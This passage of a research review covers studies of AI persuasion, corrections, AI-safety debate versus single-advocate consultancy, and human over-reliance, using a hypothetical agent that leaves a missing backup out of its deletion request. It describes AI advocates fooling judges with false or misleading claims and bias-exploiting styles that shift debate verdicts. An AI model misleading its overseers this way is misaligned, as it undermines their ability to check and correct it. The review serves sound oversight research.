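This would also help explain why the correction lowered belief by more than the whole case had raised it. The persuading model made about 13 checkable claims per conversation, and only about a quarter of them were false, so the corrector's instructions covered roughly three claims and left out the other ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign in *Levers* that false claims added to persuasion, so correcting them should have left most of the influence in place. The correction must have done more than counter the false claims. It may have made people doubt the true claims too, or the corrector may have argued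 against the theory as a whole.

### Disclosure without a counterargument

Everyone who was corrected got both the written disclosure and the rebuttal, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Other studies suggest that disclosure achieves little when nobody argues the other side. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public questions with an AI that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. The AI influenced people more when they wrote with it than when they only read its suggestions, so some may have been defending views they had just put into their own words.

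Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told people which books were sponsored after they had made a real choice. Their 2,012 participants each picked an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after the disclosure. About a third kept the book at first, and the disclosure lowered that share by only about five percentage points in the groups where a chatbot had promoted titles.

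That is a small change, but participants could only exchange the book for a dollar. Nobody described a better book to them or let them pick another. The sponsored titles were also chosen at random, so a reader steered towards one may have had no reason to regret it. Salvi and colleagues show how little people reconsider when they learn that they were steered, but not how they would respond to a good case for something else.

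The conspiracy corrections probably worked largely because of the evidence they contained. *Just the Facts* tested people's own beliefs, and removing the evidence eliminated most of the AI's effect. Costello and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person, which kept an estimated 79% of the effect (credible interval 58% to 101%). In a separate test, halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably reduce the effect. An adviser could therefore send the manager one short message that answers the agent's reasons, and lose little by not having a conversation.

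However, the adviser has to disagree. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) reports that a chatbot corrected people's misconceptions about money when instructed to, but simply discussing a misconception with a chatbot could leave people more convinced of it. A manager who pastes the agent's summary into another AI and asks to talk it through may not get a rebuttal.

### Pressure to give the expected answer

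Before the last rating, participants had confirmed in writing that they had probably been exposed to false claims, and a second AI had just told them which ones, so they could easily guess what result the researchers hoped for. Costello and colleagues reply that pressure to give the expected answer has not proved a serious problem in online experiments. They also point out that hearing the case for a theory raised belief in it but barely changed what people said they would post about it, although the pressure should have affected both answers equally.

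That is a reasonable defence of the initial rise, but a weaker one of the fall, because people answered the questions about posting before the correction. Some of the overshoot could therefore be politeness.

The lack of a group that chatted about something else matters less. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, included such a group, and belief in that group fell by only 1.4 points.

### Letting the first AI correct itself

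Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis suggested that a correction works better when it comes from the source of the original claim. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested this with a sociable chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew told 120 people something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a correction came from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot or from a web page.

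Belief fell by 2.8, 3.0 and 2.6 points respectively on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference, though the groups were too small to reveal a modest one. Sen and Lee did not ask what people believed before Drew's false statement, so their results can't show how much of its influence remained. People rated Drew as more trustworthy when Drew made the correction (5.6 out of 7) than when something else did (4.8).

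For this reason, Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes. The advantage is doubtful for the manager, because if the agent admits that it forgot to mention the backup, she may trust its next summary more than she should.

### A case built from true claims

The third experiment by Costello and colleagues is the closest to the manager's problem. When the model had to argue accurately, belief in the theory rose by 4.55 points on average. That average includes the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, where belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, belief rose by between seven and eight points. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations also raised belief, by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average conversation.

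In this experiment, the model made fewer than one false claim per conversation on average, so a corrector whose task is to rebut false claims had very little to rebut. Participants received the same correction as in the other experiments, but the paper's main text does not report their belief afterwards.

AI persuaders rarely make only true statements unless they are required to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which people or AIs argued for assigned answers. Only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. Misleading statements were still associated with success after controlling for the persuaders' other tactics.

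*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the facts accurate and the same for all 336 participants, who discussed US defence spending with a neutral chatbot or with one that stressed values favouring a cut or an increase. The two slanted chatbots moved people's preferences in opposite directions. But about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became more attached to their original view, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring an increase. An adviser who appeals to values the manager doesn't share might therefore strengthen the agent's position. This result is tentative because participants heard no rebuttal afterwards and the researchers dropped 178 of the 514 people they recruited, mostly for incomplete sessions.

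No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report how much of an AI's persuasive effect remains after someone argues the other side, when the AI's case was one-sided only in what it left out. None appears to have left a day or more between an AI's argument and the rebuttal. A modest change to the third experiment would address both gaps. The second AI could supply what the first had left out, immediately for some people and a week later for others.

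Until someone runs that experiment, the large reversals for conspiracy theories are only weak evidence that a rebuttal would help the manager. Her adviser can't tell her that the agent lied, and the right answer to a request is seldom as clear as whether aircraft trails control behaviour. But the adviser does have new facts, which seem to have been the most useful part of the corrections.

### Corrected beliefs and unaided judgment

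Someone whose adviser corrects every misleading summary might learn to spot the next one herself. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for this learning in 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged whether news items were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average after the discussions. They then judged new items without the chatbot, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fabricated items.

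The chatbot clearly corrected particular beliefs, but the evidence that it damaged people's judgment is weaker. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not change significantly, so tiredness after the conversations may explain part of the decline. Rani and colleagues also had no group that did the same task without AI.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) did include such a group. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. A chatbot that led people through the checks one question at a time made them slightly better at telling true items from false ones (d = 0.097). Neither links to sources nor a written explanation had a significant effect on this measure, but all three methods made people less willing to share false items.

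A week later the chatbot's advantage had gone. Its users had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the group that got no correction, which could be chance (p = 0.09). One session was apparently not enough to teach something that lasted. The chatbot should have had a good chance of doing so because it was built around guiding questions, which were associated with better unaided judgment afterwards in Rani and colleagues' conversations.

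## Experiments comparing two AI advocates with one

In the experiments so far, the second AI spoke only after the first had finished. AI safety researchers have mostly studied a different arrangement, in which two AIs argue from the start and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement, called debate, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, the debater with the right answer should usually win, even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

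### How debate and consultancy work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set out the procedure that most later experiments adapted:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and states how likely each one seems.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one of the answers at random, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
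3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply.
4. After one or more rounds, the judge stops the debate and gives a final probability for each answer.

To find out what the second debater adds, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advocate. This consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for. The consultant may write twice as much per turn, so the judge has about as much to read in each round as in debate. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

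An agent asking the manager to approve a deletion is much like a consultant, except that the manager doesn't know how likely the agent is to be wrong. Judges who know that a coin toss decided which answer the consultant would defend have good reason to be wary.

### Early results with stories

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a long story, together with excerpts from it and a short written argument for each of two answers. These people were no more accurate than those who saw the excerpts without the arguments.

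Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the arguments had helped little because neither side answered the other, so they added written replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the replies.

Debate did better when judges couldn't read the story and depended on what the debaters chose to quote. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The manager has the same problem, since nothing in the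 agent's summary gives her a reason to ask about a backup.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies (which have only one advocate), so adding a second advocate did not improve accuracy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

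Stronger models and better prompting changed that within a few months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time with AI debaters, 78% with an AI consultant and 60% with no help. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so it is unlikely that judges did better with debaters merely because they read more. When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, a model acting as judge became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. A second advocate may therefore matter more as models get better at arguing.

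These gains depended on evidence the judge could trust. Software marked each quotation that matched the story word for word. In a test with model judges, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could then make up a different story. The adviser who shows the manager the empty backup folder has evidence of this kind, unlike one who can only say that the migration feels rushed.

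### Does the benefit come from the replies?

A debate gives the judge a second case, and it also gives each side a chance to answer the other. The two can be separated by showing a judge two consultancies, one for each answer, in which neither consultant responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made this comparison, with a model as the judge:

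| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all the improvement came from having a second case. On the harder ones, the second case accounted for 5.3 of the 9 points, and the rest may have come from the replies. The judge was about as accurate after one round of debate as after two.

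The evidence from human judges is more limited. Written replies did not help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study, but in a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could expose the other's errors. These results suggest that an adviser who independently writes the case for keeping the old database could give the manager much of the benefit of one who answers the agent point by point. McGuire's experiments suggested the opposite, but they concerned beliefs that his students already held.

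### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19, a subject that people feel more strongly about than the plot of an obscure science fiction story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half who thought that it was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Each judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and answered again.

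Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

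So when a consultant argued against a judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

Among judges with mainstream views, the whole advantage of debate over consultancy came from judges keeping answers that were already right. These judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The share who switched from wrong to right works out at about 15.5% in both. Judges with sceptical views showed no significant difference between the two set-ups, either in these switches or in final accuracy.

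Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with a consultant. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after hearing one advocate and only slightly better after hearing two.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two set-ups at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these 51 also had more practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than the accuracy before the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at judging arguments. Each judge also did several sessions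 (6.6 consultancies or 8.8 debates on average), and 448 sessions from a few dozen people are weaker evidence than one session each from 448 people.

### When one advocate is usually right

Consultants in these experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a useful agent would be wrong far less often. The table above allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a consultant who had the right answer and 37% of sessions with one who had the wrong answer. If the consultant had been right in a share $p$ of sessions, the judges' accuracy would have been

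$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p)$$

When $p$ is about 0.7, this equals the 70% accuracy that judges achieved with debate. With a consultant who was right 90% of the time, judges would have reached 79%. Adding an opponent would then have made them less accurate overall, because the opponent would usually have argued well for the wrong answer.

This assumes that judges would respond to a reliable consultant as they did to an unreliable one, but they would probably come to trust it more. They would then do even better when it was right and even worse when it was wrong. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If the manager wrongly refuses a deletion, the company pays $4,000 for another month, but if she wrongly approves one, it loses the warranty records for good. Debating every request might cost more than it saves, while debating only the few irreversible ones could easily be worthwhile.

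### One debate per person

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided the problem of repeated sessions by showing each person in the debate experiments only one debate. They collected 507 judgments across five experiments. The topics were scientific developments that few people follow closely, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued alone for a true or a false statement, or played two debaters who each defended one of the statements.

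Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate about the question they had to answer (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The debate group started at only 41%, which complicates the result. Guessing between two answers gives 50% on average, so the group would be expected to improve a little if some people merely guessed again. Its final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, since the 95% confidence interval for 92 people runs from roughly 47% to 68%. That score is about nine points above the consultancy group's, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from −6 to 24 points.

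The pattern of switching is more convincing than the totals:

| Set-up | Began right and switched | Began wrong and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

After the debate, people who began with the right answer switched much less often than those who began with the wrong one. If people had just been guessing again, the two groups should have switched about equally often. With a consultant, the two rates were nearly equal, as we would expect if people tended to accept whichever answer the consultant argued for. The debate result is also better evidence of discernment than most studies of opposing expert witnesses could provide, because the right answer was known and people moved towards it.

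Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked people what they believed about the subject in general, for instance whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among those who were wrong about this, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, a large gain but still below the 50% expected from guessing. The debaters had no verified quotations to offer, which may have limited how far they could move these people.

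### Related questions

Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another about the same subject, to test whether the debate helped with the second question. For example, someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s on supersonic flight might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The confidence interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of the debate carried over, since this score was almost the same as when people answered the question under debate. But the difference between those two scores is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so a good deal of the benefit may have carried over, or none.

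### Several judges

If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 65% of the time. Carro and colleagues looked for this effect by forming 72 groups, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

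These were the highest final scores in the study, but the group members never voted together. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, including some from the main debate experiment, so the result is not an independent confirmation. Most of the rise came from the debate's effect on individuals. Voting itself probably added only a few points, partly because people who read the same debate can fall for the same bad argument.

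In another experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but confidence rose by about five points. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the mock jurors made fewer errors after debating the evidence about bomb residue, although they had watched live experts and had much more material to go through. For a contested deletion, the manager might do best to have two colleagues read both cases and record their answers before any discussion.

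### Models as judges

Companies may prefer to have another model judge the debate because it is faster and cheaper than a manager. The results for model judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Forcing a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree made its decisions worse.

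Earlier studies were more favourable to debate. In Khan and colleagues' best-known result for model judges, accuracy was 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found that model judges given the background and beliefs of the study's human judges reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans.

What the judge already knows probably explains much of this. Khan and colleagues' models couldn't see the story, so the debaters could give them new information. Carro and colleagues' models had most likely seen the facts about supersonic aircraft in training, so a debate could do little except give them a well-argued reason to doubt what they knew. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for a similar conclusion, that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from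 wrong ones. A model that can open the backup folder itself might do better to check its contents than to hear arguments about them.

### The missing third group

None of these experiments tested a rebuttal that arrives after an advocate has already persuaded someone. The debaters usually wrote their opening statements at the same time, and the judge saw both before answering again. Many judges already had an opinion, but it came from their own general knowledge rather than from three rounds of argument by an AI.

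The experiments therefore include only two of the three groups needed to estimate the residual framing effect. One group of judges heard both cases evenly in a debate, and the other heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In Rahman and colleagues' data, these groups ended at about 70% and 37% accuracy, so one-sided advocacy for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 33 points. None of the experiments added an opponent to those consultancies afterward, so we don't know how much of that loss a late reply would have undone. If a reply had brought accuracy back to 60%, the residual effect would be about 0.3. If it had brought accuracy back to 70%, the effect would be zero.

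The missing condition would be easy to run. After the judge gives the usual final answer in a consultancy, a second AI could argue the other side for three rounds, and the judge could then answer again. The experiment would also need a control group that hears one advocate for six rounds, since judges might change their minds simply because they had more time to think.

The existing results suggest that the appliance company would do better to change its procedure than to improve the rebuttal. When an agent wants to do something irreversible, the software could hold its request until a second agent, with the same access to the files, has written the case against it. The manager would then get both at once, so she would not form a view from the first account alone.

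## Experiments on deference and style when both sides are heard

Even if the manager gets both cases at once, she still knows which one comes from the agent that did the work, and one may be better written. Either difference could affect her decision without being evidence about the backup.

Researchers who study AI advice distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The manager over-relies on the agent if she approves a deletion that destroys the only copy of the warranty records, and under-relies on it if she refuses a safe deletion.

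### Deference to a model that is usually right

In most debate experiments, advocates defended the wrong answer half the time, so knowing which answer an advocate defended did not help judges find the right one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic case, in which people can ask an AI for its answer and know that it is usually right.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone and gave a probability. Half of them then read two arguments written by GPT-4, one for each answer. Everyone questioned a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 and then answered again. The researchers had told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and the chatbot's own answers were right for exactly three of each person's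 four questions.

Recchia and colleagues used log-odds to measure how far people moved towards the chatbot's answer. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability a person assigns to that answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% (odds of 3 to 1) has 1.10, and 90% (9 to 1) has 2.20. Going from 50% to 75% counts the same as going from 75% to 90%, because each triples the odds.

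People who had read both arguments moved 1.07 in log-odds towards the chatbot's answer, enough to take someone from 50% to about 74%. People who had not moved 1.60, enough to go from 50% to about 83%. Some deference is sensible, because a person who knows no Lojban and learns the answer of a source that is right three times in four should move from 50% to 75%, a shift of 1.10. By that standard, people who had read both arguments moved about the right distance on average, and the others moved too far.

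Even so, reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. People who had read both were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not, and simply accepting the chatbot's answers would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong (p < 0.001), and the researchers saw no matching loss on the questions it got right. If the arguments changed nothing on the questions it got right, the four-point difference overall would mean a gain of about 16 points on the ones it got wrong, though each person saw only one of those.

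The arguments also worsened people's Brier scores, which were 0.376 with them and 0.329 without (lower is better). These scores don't necessarily mean that people did worse than if they had always answered 50%. That would score 0.25 on the scale used earlier, but some researchers add the errors for both answers, which doubles every score.

Recchia and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the group without arguments deferred more confidently to a chatbot that was usually right. This can't be the whole explanation, because someone who assigned 74% confidence to every chatbot answer would score 0.188, slightly better than the 0.194 for someone who assigned 83%. The arguments probably also made people's confidence more uneven, leading some people to doubt correct answers.

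People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot had originally got wrong. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the chatbot switched to the right answer and stuck to it. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The models tested date from 2023, and a current model would probably contradict itself less often and give people fewer such clues.

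Doing their own research did not stop the AI from influencing people either. In a second study, 106 paid freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of GPT-4's claims took this as support for its conclusion. The manager could make the same mistake if she looked up the old database, confirmed that it has unpatched security flaws, and felt surer about deleting it. Opening the backup folder would be a better test because it could show that the agent's conclusion is wrong.

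### Style in debates between AIs

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the way a case is presented, apart from the quality of its evidence, affects the verdict when each side can answer the other. Each of their 369 participants judged one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story.

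In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The four styles relied on anchoring (people's tendency to stay close to what they heard first), length, technical jargon or faulty logic. The researchers assigned the style to the side accusing the culprit in half of these debates and to the other side in the rest, which separates the effect of style from the effect of being right.

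Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, since only 72 to 76 people judged each style. The data also do not show that any one style worked better than another.

People sided with the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used one of the styles and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The 8.6 points are half of this gap. But among the 72 people who judged a debate without any of these styles, 70.8% sided with the first speaker. Compared with those debates, style helped the second speaker a great deal but didn't help the first. This may be chance, or the first speakers may already have had most of the votes they could get.

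Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates, keeping a styled version only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the style and moved none away. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for speeches chosen because they influenced other judges, and an ordinary well-written summary might have less effect. But a company that trained an agent on how often people approved its requests would similarly be selecting for influence.

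Style probably had more influence because the task was difficult. Participants picked the real culprit only about 52% of the time, little better than guessing. Those who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their choice. However, this pattern depended on the story. Participants who relied on physical evidence were right more often in a case about a stolen necklace (85% against 25%) but less often in a case about a missing quarterback (63% against 76%).

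After the verdict, only 30% of people who had read a styled debate correctly named the side that used the style. These people had agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been quicker to call it biased. Those who noticed the style were no better at identifying the culprit (52% against 51%).

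### The advantage of speaking second

A debater who replies after reading the opponent's latest argument has an obvious advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured it with four models that debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore a pupil's cheating. Each side had three turns. In one format both sides wrote at the same time, and in the other the second debater saw the first one's argument before writing.

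When the debaters took turns, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. The second debater speaks last, so it can attack every argument the first one makes, and nobody can answer its final speech. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether this advantage made the verdicts worse.

People may well behave differently. A model judge receives the whole transcript before it gives a verdict, whereas a person reads one speech at a time and may settle on a view before the reply. In the experiments with people discussed earlier, either the first or the last message could have more influence, depending on timing and on how carefully people thought about the messages. Carro and colleagues used only one model as the judge and list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

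The detective debates suggest the opposite for people. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each of their four stories, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty, so the first speakers may simply have had the stronger cases.

Comparing people with models on the same debates avoids part of this problem. In the four plain debates, people sided with the first speaker 70.8% of the time, while the six model judges sided with the second speaker in 15 of their 24 verdicts. Four debates are too few to establish a general difference, but they give a company reason not to assume that a model judge will respond to speaking order as a manager would. The company could avoid the second speaker's advantage by having both agents write their cases without seeing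 each other's, but it would then lose the replies.

### Explanations for and against an answer

A company could also ask a single AI to explain why its answer might be right and why it might be wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked people to check difficult claims, half true and half false. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when the AI's usual one-sided explanation reached the right answer and when it didn't.

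| What people saw | AI's explanation right | AI's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Seeing both explanations reduced over-reliance, but people also benefited much less from the AI when it was right. This may be partly because they weren't told the AI's verdict. People given the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those given both explanations when the AI was wrong, and slightly better when it was right, but they took two and a half minutes to check a claim, compared with one minute for people given the AI's usual explanation.

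GPT-3.5 was also bad at arguing for false claims. People sometimes found that both explanations supported the same answer, because the model had failed to argue its assigned side. Newer models would reveal the correct answer this way less often.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, repeated the comparison with newer models and did show people the AI's answer. High school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of the graduates to solve, and the AI was right on four of the eight each person saw.

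People who saw only an explanation supporting the answer accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. The second group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a gap of about 21 points between the two rates instead of 16, but was also less willing to accept any answer. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 60.4% compared with 58.3%, and with 25 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance.

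### Second opinions

The adviser in the running example has its own view, which may match the agent's. Three preregistered experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested adding a second opinion to an AI's recommendation. Always showing the second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, whether the opinion came from other people or from another AI model. When people could choose when to ask their peers for one, over-reliance fell in some cases without a rise in under-reliance. They may have asked mainly when they already had doubts, and if so, the option would not help a manager whose summary gives her no reason to doubt it.

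Agreement between advisers can be more dangerous than a single bad recommendation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on panels of AIs when the panel was unanimous, and even one dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. An adviser that disagrees could therefore help the manager even if several other agents have approved the deletion.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams of people who answered questions with help from AIs. Teams that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct advice, but 64.5% when they had started with a wrong answer and one of the AIs had agreed with it.

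That last result is relevant when a rebuttal arrives late. If a manager has already decided to approve the deletion and the agent agrees with her, she may discount an adviser who disagrees with them both. A second agent that tends to miss the same problems as the first could make this worse by seeming to confirm her decision again.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

An adviser that makes people more cautious helps only if they tend to accept too much. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and people rejected its advice in 30.5%. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they were right about 64% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. Richer displays of the AI's advice made people agree with it more often but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

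The effect of hearing both sides on total errors depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right in a share $a$ of cases. With the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues measured, people would judge correctly in the following shares of cases:

$$\text{one side: } 0.740\,a + 0.420\,(1-a) \qquad \text{both sides: } 0.677\,a + 0.531\,(1-a)$$

The first term in each formula covers right answers that people accept, and the second covers wrong answers that they reject. People make fewer mistakes hearing both sides when $a$ is below about 64%, and fewer hearing one side when it is above that. With the rates from Si and colleagues, the threshold is 60%.

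The table applies the formulas to 1,000 requests from an agent that is right 75% or 95% of the time.

| Agent's accuracy | What the manager reads | Sound requests refused | Unsound requests approved | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | One side | 195 | 145 | 340 |
| 75% | Both sides | 242 | 117 | 359 |
| 95% | One side | 247 | 29 | 276 |
| 95% | Both sides | 307 | 23 | 330 |

Giving the manager both sides causes more wrong refusals for each wrong approval it prevents when the agent is more accurate. With an agent that is 75% accurate, it prevents 28 wrong approvals and causes 47 wrong refusals, or about 1.7 refusals for each approval prevented. With one that is 95% accurate, it prevents only five or six wrong approvals and causes 60 wrong refusals, or about 11 for each.

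Like the earlier estimate for debate, these figures assume that people would respond the same way whatever the AI's record. The participants also could not check the AI's solutions, whereas the manager can open the backup folder. An adviser that points her to evidence she can check may therefore cause fewer wrong refusals than the table's estimates.

The table also counts both kinds of mistake equally. If each wrong refusal costs $4,000, hearing both sides pays for itself when a wrong deletion costs more than about $7,000 for an agent that is right 75% of the time, or about $43,000 for one that is right 95% of the time. Permanently losing the records of a few hundred customers with open warranty claims could well cost more than $43,000. Mistakenly moving the old database to cheap storage would probably cost less than $7,000, because staff could restore it in an afternoon.
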